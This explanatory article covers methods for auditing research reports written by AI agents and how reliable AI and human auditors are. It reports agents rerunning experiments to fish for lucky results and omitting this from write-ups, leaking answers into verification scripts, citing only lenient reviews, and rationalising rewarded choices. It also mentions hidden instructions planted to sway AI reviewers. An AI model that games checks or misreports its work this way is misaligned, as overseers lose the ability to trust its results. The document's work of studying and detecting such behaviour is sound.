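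The two methods work well together because they make different mistakes. Of the 129 numbers not used in tuning, the checker accepted 57, including six that were unsupported. The LLM verifier rejected five of those six and none of the other 51. Of the numbers the checker did not certify, the verifier accepted 50, and 40 of those were traceable. An auditor could accept the numbers that pass both tests and have a person review the rest, starting with those that fail both. However, the verifier relies on the three entries the checker supplies, so it can't recognise a source outside them.

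The program did worse when the researchers replaced word overlap with embeddings, which compare meaning. At a cut-off chosen for similar precision, it certified only 21 of the 129 numbers. In a result file, one short label may be the only difference between a mean and a standard deviation.

A coding agent that can search the whole folder avoids the limit of three entries, but it can also miss many problems. People confirmed 142 of the 144 problems that Claude Code reported in 30 of the papers Chen and colleagues studied, a precision of 98.6%. They confirmed 270 of the 337 that Codex reported in the same papers. The study didn't measure recall, but unless the two agents divided the papers into claims very differently, Claude Code must have missed a large share of the real problems.

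### An agent with 14% of its numbers certified

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran their checker on the whole benchmark. It finished on 99 submissions with suitable numbers, 14,577 in total. Most of the other submissions had folders or result files that were too large. The last column shows how often the benchmark's judge, which checked only two or three points per paper on this subject, marked numbers as untraceable.

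| Agent | Submissions checked | Numbers certified | Values absent from the files | Judge's number checks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 75.6% | 0.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 62.8% | 0.8% | 8.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 17.3% | 6.1% | 58.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 16.7% | 5.1% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 13.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 | 11.5% | 4.5% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 13 | 8.6% | 6.6% | 52.8% |
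| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 8.2% | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 | 7.8% | 3.2% | 55.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 stands out because the judge rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the checker certified only 14% of its numbers. The researchers hypothesize that its headline numbers are correct, so it does well with a judge that checks only those, while its other numbers are as hard to trace as those of weaker agents. When they read 14 of its uncertified numbers, they found that some were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, and others were not in any file because the agent had calculated them while writing.

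The hypothesis depends on the checker working equally well on every agent's files. The researchers argue that it does, because in the labelled sample it certified 50% of Sol's traceable numbers and 49% of the other agents'. But if the checker found only half of Sol's traceable numbers, it couldn't have certified 63% of all Sol's numbers with so few mistakes. The two rates are probably similar because the researchers aimed to draw about 40% of the labelled numbers in each paper from the certified ones, regardless of how many the checker had certified in that paper.

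The gap between agents may therefore partly reflect how clearly they label their results. GPT-5.6 Sol may use the same words in its files and its papers. Labelling more of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers by hand would show whether this is the case. Until then, the 14% doesn't mean that the other 86% are wrong.

All of this comes from one benchmark in the computational and physical sciences, with papers written in LaTeX and results in readable text files. The split between misattributed and absent numbers could differ elsewhere, particularly on tasks where the agent cannot get a real result.

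### Numbers the agent calculated itself

The checker can only match values that are already in the files. If the agent averaged three results to get the 12% and never saved the average, the checker would mark the number as untraced or match it to an unrelated value. The annotators' rules are equally strict, counting a number as traceable only if an entry gives its value. Some of the six "not found" numbers might pass under the ordinary standard for support, which lets the reader do the arithmetic.

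*NumTrace* (2026) audits AI agents that write financial analyses. For each number, it records whether the agent copied it from one source or computed it. For computed numbers, it also keeps the formula and the location of every input, so an auditor can repeat the calculation. *NumTrace* also compares each number with a reference answer. New research has no reference answers, but an auditor can still recalculate an average without one.

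An auditor can trace a reported number to the run that produced it only if the run logged the inputs. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes that agents keep a record linking each claim to its evidence as they work. In its example, an agent claims an improvement of 4.2 percentage points, but the log shows a smaller one. With such a record, a reviewer could list all the contradicted claims and go straight to the log entry for each. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, nobody has yet built or tested the proposed checker. For papers without such records, the auditor has to find the likely inputs and redo the calculation by hand, which is worth doing first for the numbers the conclusion depends on.

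## Finding selective reporting and motivated reasoning

Checks on citations, code and numbers all start from a statement in the report, so a report can pass them all and still mislead through selective reporting or motivated reasoning. To catch either, an auditor has to compare the whole report with what the agent did and what it could have found.

### Twenty trials of a useless method

Suppose method A does nothing. An agent compares it with the baseline in 20 independent trials, each with fresh data and new seeds, and tests each time whether method A had lower error, at the 5% significance level. A useless method passes such a test by luck 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of the 20 trials passes is:

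1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

Suppose trial 14 of 20 passes with a p-value of .03, and the agent writes, "In a controlled comparison, method A had significantly lower error than the baseline (p = .03)." The agent leaves the other 19 trials out of the report.

| Check on trial 14 | Result |
|---|---|
| The log exists and the code matches the description | Pass |
| The numbers trace to the right run | Pass |
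| The recalculated p-value matches | Pass |
| A re-run with the same data and seeds gives the same result | Pass |
| A re-run with fresh data and new seeds is significant | Fails 95% of the time |
| The report mentions every trial the agent completed | Fail |

A re-run with fresh data would probably show no effect, but only the list of all 20 trials shows how the agent came to report one. The list also lets the auditor apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of trials. A single success then counts only if its p-value is below .0025, and trial 14's is not. With this stricter threshold, a useless method has about a 5% chance of passing at least once in 20 trials.

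Selection also inflates the size of the effect. The best of 20 random results lies, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. If luck alone moves the measured change in error by a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, the best of 20 trials of a useless method will appear to cut error by about 12 points.

The 64% figure assumes one-sided tests and independent trials. If the agent uses two-sided tests, half of the false positives will go against method A, and the chance of at least one false success drops to 40%. Trials that share a test set aren't independent, which usually makes at least one false success less likely but several at once more likely.

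### Comparing reported runs with completed runs

To find unreported runs, an auditor can count the runs in the launch scripts and logs and check them against a record the agent can't edit, such as the bill for computing time. If the reported experiments needed 300 hours of processor time and the bill shows 3,000, the auditor should ask how the other 2,700 were used. Much of that time may have gone to debugging and crashed runs. Leaving out a run is reasonable if the reason would have applied whatever the result was. That is usually true of a crash, but not of a run the agent called a "glitch" only after seeing its score.

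*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a case from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Two agents, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique that would match a recently published one they had never seen. When they struggled to make progress, both reran near-identical training runs, which made them more likely to get a good score by chance. In its transcript, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved version of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures. Sol didn't mention them in its write-up at all.

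Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of the published technique's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% when the researchers compared equal training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed.

According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the agents submitted the best result for each dataset, which inflates scores more than choosing the single best run. Suppose an agent makes five equivalent runs and scores each on four datasets, and chance varies each score independently, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Choosing the run with the best average raises the reported average by about 1.2 points, while choosing the best score on each dataset raises it by about 2.3. An auditor can spot this by checking whether all the scores in a row of the results table come from the same run.

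Both write-ups also barely acknowledged existing methods, even where the agents' reasoning showed that they had built on them. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, but left out that the methods they presented were unhelpful, already known, or both. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the published technique in training. It searched the starting code for the technique's abbreviation, "SDPO", and based its method on a partial version of the technique, but never mentioned it. Searching the trajectory for the names of known methods would catch this kind of omission.

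### Comparing the plan with the analysis

A list of runs won't expose an agent that ran one experiment and analysed it 20 ways. To catch that, the auditor needs to compare the report with a plan dated before the results, checking the outcome measure, the exclusions, the number of runs and the rule for reaching a verdict. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for support, for example, it was mostly the verdict rule that disappeared. The auditor can then check whether the agent had seen results before making each change and whether the report discloses it.

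A plan that specifies only the main quantity to estimate still leaves an agent many choices. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026), agents carried out 4,946 analyses on three questions: whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy positions closer to their stated ideology. All agents working on a question had to estimate the same quantity, but they chose their own exclusions, adjustments and statistical models. On the television question, even the analyses that passed an audit differed in the direction of the effect they found.

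The researchers also varied the instructions. An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then read the full transcript of each run and judged whether the analysis was valid.

| What the agent's instructions said | Analyses that passed the audit |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis is probably false | 79% |
| Nothing about the hypothesis | 77% |
| The hypothesis is true | 78% |
| Search for the analysis that best supports the hypothesis | 47% |
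| The same, by any means, and keep the purpose out of the report | 43% |

The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher under the last instruction than under the first, depending on the question. Most of that difference comes from telling agents to search for support. Telling them only that the hypothesis was true or false made a modest difference, which matches studies of human analysts. However, Miao and colleagues found opposite tendencies in agents with opposite beliefs about immigration, so the effect of a prior belief may depend on the topic or on how the belief is worded in the prompt.

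### What the AI auditor let through

The auditor removed many of the more aggressive analyses, which narrowed but did not close the gap in results between the instructions. It still passed 43% of the analyses by agents told to find support by any means. It passed 52% for agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the auditor's own model, and 16% for those on Qwen3 Coder. Sonnet may have done better analyses or hidden its search for support better, or the auditor may have favoured its own model's work.

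The 43% isn't a miss rate, because some agents may have ignored the order and analysed the data properly, and nobody independently labelled the runs to find out. Bertran and colleagues call the evaluation of such auditors an open question. In under 1% of analyses, the agent's verdict contradicted the direction of its own estimate. The auditor didn't catch these errors consistently, and the researchers corrected them with a simple program that compared the verdict with the estimate.

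The printed scoring guide has questions about the choice of method, the robustness checks and whether the conclusion fits the estimate, but none about how many analyses the agent tried. The auditor often flagged specification search (trying many versions of an analysis to find a favourable one) anyway, and might have caught more of it if asked about it explicitly.

An audit of a single run cannot detect that a user ran several agents and chose which report to publish. If honest agents support a hypothesis 20% of the time, a user who launches five of them has a 67% chance of getting at least one supportive report. The user can publish only that report, and it will pass an audit because the agent that wrote it did nothing wrong. To catch this, the auditor would have to see all the sessions on the user's account or repeat the analysis.

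An auditor could repeat an analysis many times, as Bertran and colleagues did with one human team's method from an earlier study of referees. They gave agents the documented method and let them fill in the undocumented details. The results clustered around the team's estimate, so the undocumented choices had mattered little. If a reported estimate lay at the edge of such a cluster, the auditor would have reason to suspect selection. The repeated analyses may share errors, though, so an estimate in the middle isn't necessarily right.

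### Searching for contrary evidence

In a report based on reading, an agent can omit unfavourable sources in the same way. Venkit and colleagues found that deep research products often gave one-sided answers to debate questions. To look for missing sources, an auditor can:

1. write down the opposite of the main conclusion and search for evidence of it, with the same search tools and cut-off date the agent had;
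2. look through later papers that cite the report's main sources, since these may include failed replications;
3. list the pages that the agent opened but didn't cite.

Suppose an agent reports that method B works, citing three favourable studies, and the auditor finds five good studies in which B failed. The agent reported selectively if it had opened those five studies and searched badly if it never found them, but the conclusion needs to change either way. The method of Singha Roy and colleagues would miss all five because it looks for contradicting evidence only in the documents a report cites.

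Agents can also be selective about criticism. In another 2026 paper by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished conference papers. The original authors rejected both resulting papers. According to R&D World, a trade publication, the agents had several tools for reviewing their drafts. On one paper, the agent's own review never recommended acceptance in ten rounds. A more lenient tool recommended acceptance on early drafts, and the agents gave it too much weight and cited it in their final reports. Checking that citation alone would not reveal the selective reporting, because the tool did recommend acceptance.

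When a conclusion rests on experiments, someone has to run the experiments that could refute it. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that because agents have made results trivial to produce, people should use agents to try to falsify hypotheses instead of building narratives around positive findings.

### Explanations that the agent's own data contradict

Sometimes the contrary evidence is already in the agent's files. In *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Eulig (2026) had coding agents study a simulated light sensor embedded in ice and determine whether photon arrival times could distinguish muons from electrons. One reliable measure is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first, which is higher for muons.

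Three of the five agents that received only the research question computed a similar but misleading measure, the share of photons in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own time range. At 10 metres, this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The gap arises because electron events contain about eight times as many photons, so a few late ones stretch the time range and most of the others fall into its first quarter. The agents instead attributed it to electrons producing a sharper burst of early light. With a fixed one-nanosecond window, the same data give 0.17 for electrons and 0.37 for muons. At 25 metres, the agents' measure showed no difference between the two.

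Another agent received background notes with a false claim about the particles. It checked the data and correctly rejected the claim, but then defended its own choice of measure with claims that its tables contradicted. For example, it said muon photons have a natural spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own value at 10 metres was 6.73. Testing whether an agent rejects someone else's false claim therefore doesn't show whether it will check its own claims.

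Eulig found a sound result with a wrong explanation in four of 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight with two Gemini models. These counts don't show how common the problem is, because all four Claude cases came from two of the four prompts, and a different mix of prompts would give a different rate. In three of those four cases, the agent hadn't calculated the number that contradicts its explanation, so it didn't ignore a result it had seen.

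Eulig proposes a check that works from the explanation itself:

1. Write down why the agent thinks its result holds.
2. Turn this into a prediction about a setting that the agent didn't use to justify the explanation.
3. Find data for that setting, or do one more run.
4. If the prediction fails, have a person review the claim.

The agent might say that method A reduced error because it handles long documents better. If so, the improvement should be smaller on short documents, and if it is just as large, the explanation is probably wrong. A smaller improvement wouldn't confirm the explanation, because a wrong explanation may still lead to a correct prediction for the setting the auditor chose.

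This check flagged four of Eulig's seven cases. The other three needed a second check, which recalculates the result with a measure already known to be right. New research may not have such a measure. Eulig designed both checks after labelling the cases, so catching all seven doesn't show how many they would catch in new work.

### Repeating the task with the favoured conclusion reversed

An auditor who can run the agent again can reverse either the conclusion it is asked to support or the data.

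| What the auditor reverses | If the evidence determines the answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The favoured conclusion, with the same data | The answer stays the same | The answer follows the request |
| The data, with the same question | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |

The first test needs several runs with each instruction because agents vary. If an agent would say "supported" half the time under either instruction, a single pair of runs has a 25% chance of seeming to follow the instructions. At the $1.68 per analysis in the study by Miao and colleagues, ten runs with each instruction would cost about $34. If the experiments are too expensive to repeat, the auditor can give the finished result tables to new agents with opposite instructions and compare their conclusions, though this doesn't test the choice of experiments.

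If the answer changes to match the request, the auditor knows that instructions can sway the model on this question. To judge whether they swayed the original report, the auditor also needs the original prompt, which shows what the user asked for. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose prompts along with their code and data.

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) changes the data in biological research tasks. When it removed the evidence for the expected answer, Claude agents still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. In 35% of these runs, the agents said the data couldn't settle the question, but they gave the expected answer anyway in 84% of those cases. The agents both reported the problem and gave some other response in only about 6% of the runs.

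When the study reversed the evidence, many agents kept the expected answer. In most of these runs, the agent never mentioned that the data conflicted with well-known biology, which might have been a reasonable ground for distrusting them. The agents may have remembered the answer from training. A claim audit would still count this as a failure, because the agent's report presents the data as the basis for an answer that didn't depend on them.

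### Whether readers of the reasoning text notice

An auditor who has the trajectory can look for motivated reasoning in the agent's reasoning text. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) tested whether language models that read such text can recognise motivated reasoning. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning. Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model can faithfully record reasoning that was slanted from the start, so faithful text can still contain an unfair argument.

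Researchers trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from the scores they receive. In one setting, they rewarded it for recommending a smaller benefit now over a larger one later, then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training continued, the model broke the principles more often and increasingly twisted them to justify its choice. In one case, it was required to choose the greatest long-term benefit but chose the immediate one, saying of the larger benefit, "I may not even need it in a year". The same pattern appeared when they rewarded choosing the later benefit and the principles required the immediate one, and in three other settings.

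An untrained copy of the same small model then judged whether each answer followed the principles, once from the answer alone and once with the reasoning included. In a growing number of cases, it spotted the violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases. It also graded how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. On 50 examples, its scores matched one researcher's exactly in 27 and were within a point in 46.

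These results come from one small model family, and the researchers ran each experiment once. Their main prompt also asked the model to state its preferred answer before working through the principles, which invites rationalisation. When they told it only to follow the principles, motivated reasoning still usually increased, but less smoothly. None of the tasks involved research. The larger reader was also judging a much weaker model, an advantage that an auditor of a frontier agent may not have.

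Even so, the experiment suggests that an auditor would be wise to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion before reading the agent's argument for it. They can then search the reasoning text for admissions like Fable 5's remark about fishing for checkpoints.

### Observed omissions and inferred motives

An auditor can observe that a report leaves out a run or that an answer follows the instructions, but has to infer why. In most of these cases, more than one explanation is plausible.

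| Observed | Possible motive | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reran near-identical runs and didn't fully disclose them | To make a useless method look good | Confusion or incoherent behaviour, which Owen and Bye don't rule out |
| The final report cites the most lenient review | To make the paper look better | The agent misjudged which tool was reliable |
| An explanation contradicts the agent's tables | To defend a choice it had already made | An ordinary mistake in physics |
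| The answer stays the same after the data change | To give the expected answer | Memory, or reasonable distrust of the data |
| Reasoning twists the written principles after training | To justify the behaviour that training rewarded | Less likely, because the researchers chose the reward and reversed it |

Eulig writes that the agents' stated reasoning faithfully reflects their actual inference, but lists as a limitation that nobody verified this. InnovationEval has better evidence of awareness, since its transcripts show that both agents recognised the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Owen and Bye still don't conclude that the agents cheated intentionally.

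An audit finding should describe the omission and its effect, for example "the report gives one of 20 trials, and the result is not significant after correction". That is enough to justify withdrawing or correcting the claim. The motive matters more for deciding whether to trust the agent with other work. Before inferring a motive, the auditor should at least show that the agent's choices consistently favour the conclusion it was rewarded for or asked to reach.

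### Detection rates

None of these studies measures how often an auditor finds selective reporting in the ordinary work of current research agents. The closest figure comes from Luo and colleagues, whose 2025 auditor caught 67% of post-hoc selection cases when it had the logs and code. Siow and colleagues report a single recall figure for RIDAR that covers selective reporting and 13 other types of violation, so its recall for selective reporting alone could be much lower. In InnovationEval, people found the reruns by reviewing the submissions and transcripts, and there is no count of what they may have missed.

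Howe and Carroll measured how well a model's scores for motivated reasoning agreed with one person's, on tasks far from research. A detection rate for ordinary research runs would be harder to establish, because it requires knowing which runs involved motivated reasoning. Researchers can know this when they supply the motive themselves, through a reward, a hint or an instruction, but an auditor who catches those cases may still miss motives that nobody planted.

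## Choosing an auditor and measuring its mistakes

The auditor of the report on method A could be a short program, a language model, an agent, a scientist, or a scientist working with an agent. All of them make mistakes. A count of unsupported claims means little until someone has measured how many the auditor misses and how many sound claims it flags.

| Auditor | Good at | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
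| Fixed program | Numbers, links, seeds and missing files, with the same verdict every time | Misses anything its rules don't cover |
| LLM judge that reads only text | Large numbers of citations, and conclusions stronger than the printed results | Can't check the text against the work, and often raises false alarms |
| Agent that opens files and runs code | Following a claim through long records, and repeating an analysis | Depends on how well the records are organised, and may share the author's mistakes |
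| Human expert | Judging whether the experiment suits the question | Slow, and overlooks many errors in a long report |
| Human expert with an audit agent | Settling disputed flags and checking important claims | Expensive, and the expert may defer to the agent |

The evidence given to an auditor can matter more than the model it runs on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested three language-model judges with and without the source document. Their F1 scores were 0.34 to 0.48 with the document and 0.19 to 0.22 without it, so every judge with the document outscored every judge without it. The judges without the document still found 69% to 75% of the errors, so their low scores come mostly from false alarms.

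### One auditor, three sets of records

*DiscoveryAgent* tested how much the organisation of the records matters. Three systems had each built a program to classify variable stars: DiscoveryAgent itself, an AI scientist called Kosmos, and a general coding agent. DiscoveryAgent saves its full state after every query, sorted by research round, with a readable summary and a version history of the code. Kosmos supplied 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and other files. The coding agent left one large working directory with no particular structure.

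The researchers took 50 claims from each system's final report and had Claude models corrupt 25 of them, repeating this with five different random selections. Some changes altered a result or a sample size, while others removed a caveat or claimed a validation step that never took place. An auditor running on GPT-5.6-Sol then searched the records and labelled every claim "supported", "misrepresented" or "uncertain". Only a "misrepresented" label counted as catching an error.

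The auditor's F1 score was 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's records and lower on the other two sets, and the gap widened with weaker auditor models. Given only the report, it scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. An auditor that flagged every claim would have scored 0.667, so without records this one probably missed most of the corrupted claims.

The errors the auditor missed suggest why the organisation of the records matters. The Kosmos report had inflated the coverage of one type of measurement from 44.3% to 58.7%. The auditor caught this in only three of six audits, because the obvious summary file only pointed to another file with the true value. In the coding agent's report, the corruption removed a warning that the same data had been used both to choose and to evaluate the model. The auditor missed this in all three audits. The evidence was in the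 records, but it was scattered across separate experiments.

The comparison has some weaknesses. DiscoveryAgent's developers ran it, each system contributed one set of records from one task, and the records differed in content as well as organisation. Some corruptions were also harder to spot than others, but DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained when the researchers compared corruptions that language models had rated as similarly difficult.

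The score of 0.965 also comes from a test in which half of the claims were false. In a report where only 5% of the claims are false, if the auditor catches 96.5% of the false claims and wrongly flags 3.5% of the true ones, only about 59% of its flags are correct.

### What the ninefold and fourteenfold gains measure

*DiscoveryAgent* also tested human reviewers. The researchers generated a paper from an unfinished DiscoveryAgent run on protein mutations and planted 36 errors in it. Eight machine learning researchers, split at random into two groups of four, each had an hour to find errors.

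One group had the paper and the code, could search by keyword, and was not allowed to use AI. The other group also had the saved records and an audit agent that could read them but not change them.

| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported by the group | 21 | 33 | 1.6 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 (4.8%) | 14 (42.4%) | 9 |
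| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 | 14 |

The ninefold gain is in the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, which is closer to precision. The fourteenfold gain is in the number of planted errors each person found, which is closer to recall. The abstract says people with audit agents found 14 times as many "valid errors", but the study counted only planted ones. The 39 reported problems that matched no planted error may include real flaws in the agent's work.

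Both ratios depend on the single planted error that the group without the agent found. If that group had found one more among its 21 reports, the fourteenfold gain would have been sevenfold, and the ninefold gain would have been about four and a half times. The absolute figures are more informative. A person found about 10% of the planted errors in an hour with the agent and less than 1% without it.

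The study can't show whether the agent or the extra records caused the difference, because the second group received both. It also didn't test a group with the code and an ordinary coding agent, although most reviewers today would have some AI help.

People can correct the audit agent too. In one session the agent reported a statistical inconsistency, and the participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper. The agent then recognised that the two numbers measured different things and withdrew the objection.

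### Experts as a standard of truth

Researchers often treat human verdicts as the correct answers when they test an automatic auditor. Huang and colleagues tested how reliable those verdicts are by hiding claims with known answers among the real claims experts were checking. The experts were PhD-level specialists checking reports on questions they had proposed in their own fields, and they knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Working alone, they were right on 60.8% of the hidden claims.

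Four in five of the hidden claims were unsupported, so an auditor who rejected all of them would have scored 80%. The experts must have accepted at least about a quarter of the unsupported claims, even if they wrongly rejected every supported one.

The researchers then required any AI agent that disagreed with the recorded verdict on a claim to submit its evidence, and asked the experts to decide whether to change the verdict. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, 90.9% of the verdicts on the hidden claims were right. Part of the gain may come from better agents or from the chance to look again. Even so, having experts settle specific disagreements seems more sensible than having them read a long report unaided.

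King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of journal articles with reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. But an excellent review of an article's argument can still miss a number copied from the wrong run.

### Referees that read and editors that opened the code

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, reports the largest recent test of agents checking each other. Maier (2026) describes the experiment in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and founded a journal. Most of the studies trained or examined small language models, so other agents could check them by running code.

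The journal's referees cost $52.65 for 1,408 reviews, or about four cents each, and read only the text. In a test on 16 flawed drafts and their corrected versions, they caught the flaw in 11 of the drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the corrected versions. The corrections disclosed the limitation, but the referees couldn't distinguish a disclosed weakness from a hidden one.

When a shortage of credit stopped the referees, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious problem in each:

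- a program meant to verify answers looked them up in the answer key;
- a prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover;
- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Another agent saw the editor's warning, checked its own submission and found leaked answers. Without them, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

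A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. Criticisms the referees had called major overturned the paper's main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. A referee's objection was therefore a good reason to run a test, but it did not reliably predict the result. An auditor who followed up only the major criticisms would have missed almost a quarter of the overturned conclusions.

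Other agents recalculated headline findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. Maier concludes that the agents reliably checked numbers against outputs and code against claims. The evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because reproducing every claim doesn't show how often the checkers would catch a false one. The editor caught problems in three submissions, but none of the three was sound, so they don't show how often the editor would wrongly flag sound work.

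The agents were much worse at interpreting results. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, they treated this as proof that no effect existed. A check that only recalculates the p-value would miss all of these errors.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research. That finding calls for caution because it comes from two Gemini models that read the papers as text, and in the same project, all 21 text-only judge setups tested on a hosted service failed a basic check with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from one laboratory with a structured process for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human ones.

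### Twelve passes from one judge, six from another

Two auditors can each be consistent and still disagree with each other. Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 *Into the Unknown* submissions with Claude Opus 5.5, using the same instructions and integrity rubric as the official judge, GPT-6 Astra. The official judge had passed six of the 30 on integrity. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12: five of those six, and seven that the official judge had failed.

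Random variation doesn't explain the gap. On submissions graded more than once, the official judge agreed with itself on 93% to 99% of rubric items and the second judge on 98% to 100%, although the second judge graded only four submissions more than once. The two judges agreed with each other on 81% of the integrity items, with a kappa of 0.38.

A submission has about 18 integrity items on average and must pass all of them, so a small difference in how often items pass makes a large difference in how many submissions pass. If each item passed independently 90% of the time, 15% of submissions would pass, and if each passed 95% of the time, 40% would. The share of items the second judge failed was 5.4 percentage points lower per submission, on average, which was enough to double the number of passes.

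| Maker of the agent | Submissions | Items failed, GPT-6 Astra as judge | Items failed, Claude Opus 5.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Anthropic | 13 | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Makers of open-weight models | 9 | 27.6% | 23.9% |

The failure rate found by Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, fell by the most percentage points for Anthropic's agents. This could be favouritism, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. OpenAI's agents had the largest relative drop, at nearly two thirds. Both judges ranked the three groups in the same order, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's agents came first only because an OpenAI model was the judge.

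The second judge also ran in different software with different limits on file access, so the difference between models may not explain the whole gap. Nobody has checked the disputed items by hand to see which judge was right more often. Until someone does, anyone reporting a pass rate from this benchmark should also name the judge.

### When auditors share mistakes

Adding more judges helps less than it seems to if they tend to be wrong about the same claims. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

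effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored shared errors.

The loss of independent votes was greater in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), where a correlation of 0.39 reduced nine judges to the equivalent of 2.2. A unanimous verdict is not proof, because all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. Independent judges would have been expected to agree on a wrong answer less than once.

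A second auditor catches fewer of the first auditor's misses when their mistakes are positively correlated. Suppose two auditors each miss 36% of unsupported claims. If their mistakes are independent, about 13% of those claims get past both auditors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, about 22% do (0.36² + 0.39 × 0.36 × 0.64).

Different kinds of auditors may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Shared training habits or an overly literal reading of the rubric could explain this. Some apparent errors may also come from disagreement among the human raters.

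The auditor may also share the author's mistakes. If the agent that wrote the report on method A misunderstood a statistical test, an auditor running on the same model may accept the error. About two thirds of the agents in the 936-agent study ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that agents from the same model families shared blind spots. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, mentions a protein design team that made one agent the reviewer. This helped but didn't guarantee correct results, because the agents shared assumptions.

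Some auditors, including RIDAR, therefore combine models from different companies. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

But GPT-5.4 may just have been a better reviewer. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two GPT-5.4 reviews, and a review by a small, cheap model from another company was no better than one by Claude. An auditor from a different company is probably worth having, but only if it is about as capable as the best auditor available.

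Auditors that read text can also share a vulnerability to hidden instructions, which an author may exploit. Torres points to published papers with such instructions in their figures, written to make AI reviewers more favourable. A fixed program that compares numbers with files would ignore the instructions.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Planting errors is the easiest way to measure how many an auditor misses, because the tester knows where they are. The result may not carry over to errors that agents make on their own.

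A planted error usually changes the report and leaves the records intact, so a careful auditor can find the contradiction. A natural error may be in the records too. In a genetics study, DiscoveryAgent had to group related genes and did so by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" counted as a family. A report that described this rule accurately would match the code and the logs, but its conclusion would still be unsound. The scientists found the mistake in a later audit.

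In the same study, the agent claimed that a class of genes it had identified was rich in potential drug targets. An audit agent allowed to run new analyses repeated the work and controlled for how thoroughly scientists had already studied each gene. Most of the pattern weakened, and only the link to small-molecule drugs remained. Neither mistake resembles the eight types of corruption in the test that produced the score of 0.965.

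Testers also choose how hard the planted errors are. For its human experiment, *DiscoveryAgent* started with 75 proposed errors and removed the easy ones, the duplicates and those that would be almost impossible to find in an hour. The 10% detection rate applies to the remaining 36, and a different selection could have produced a much higher or lower rate.

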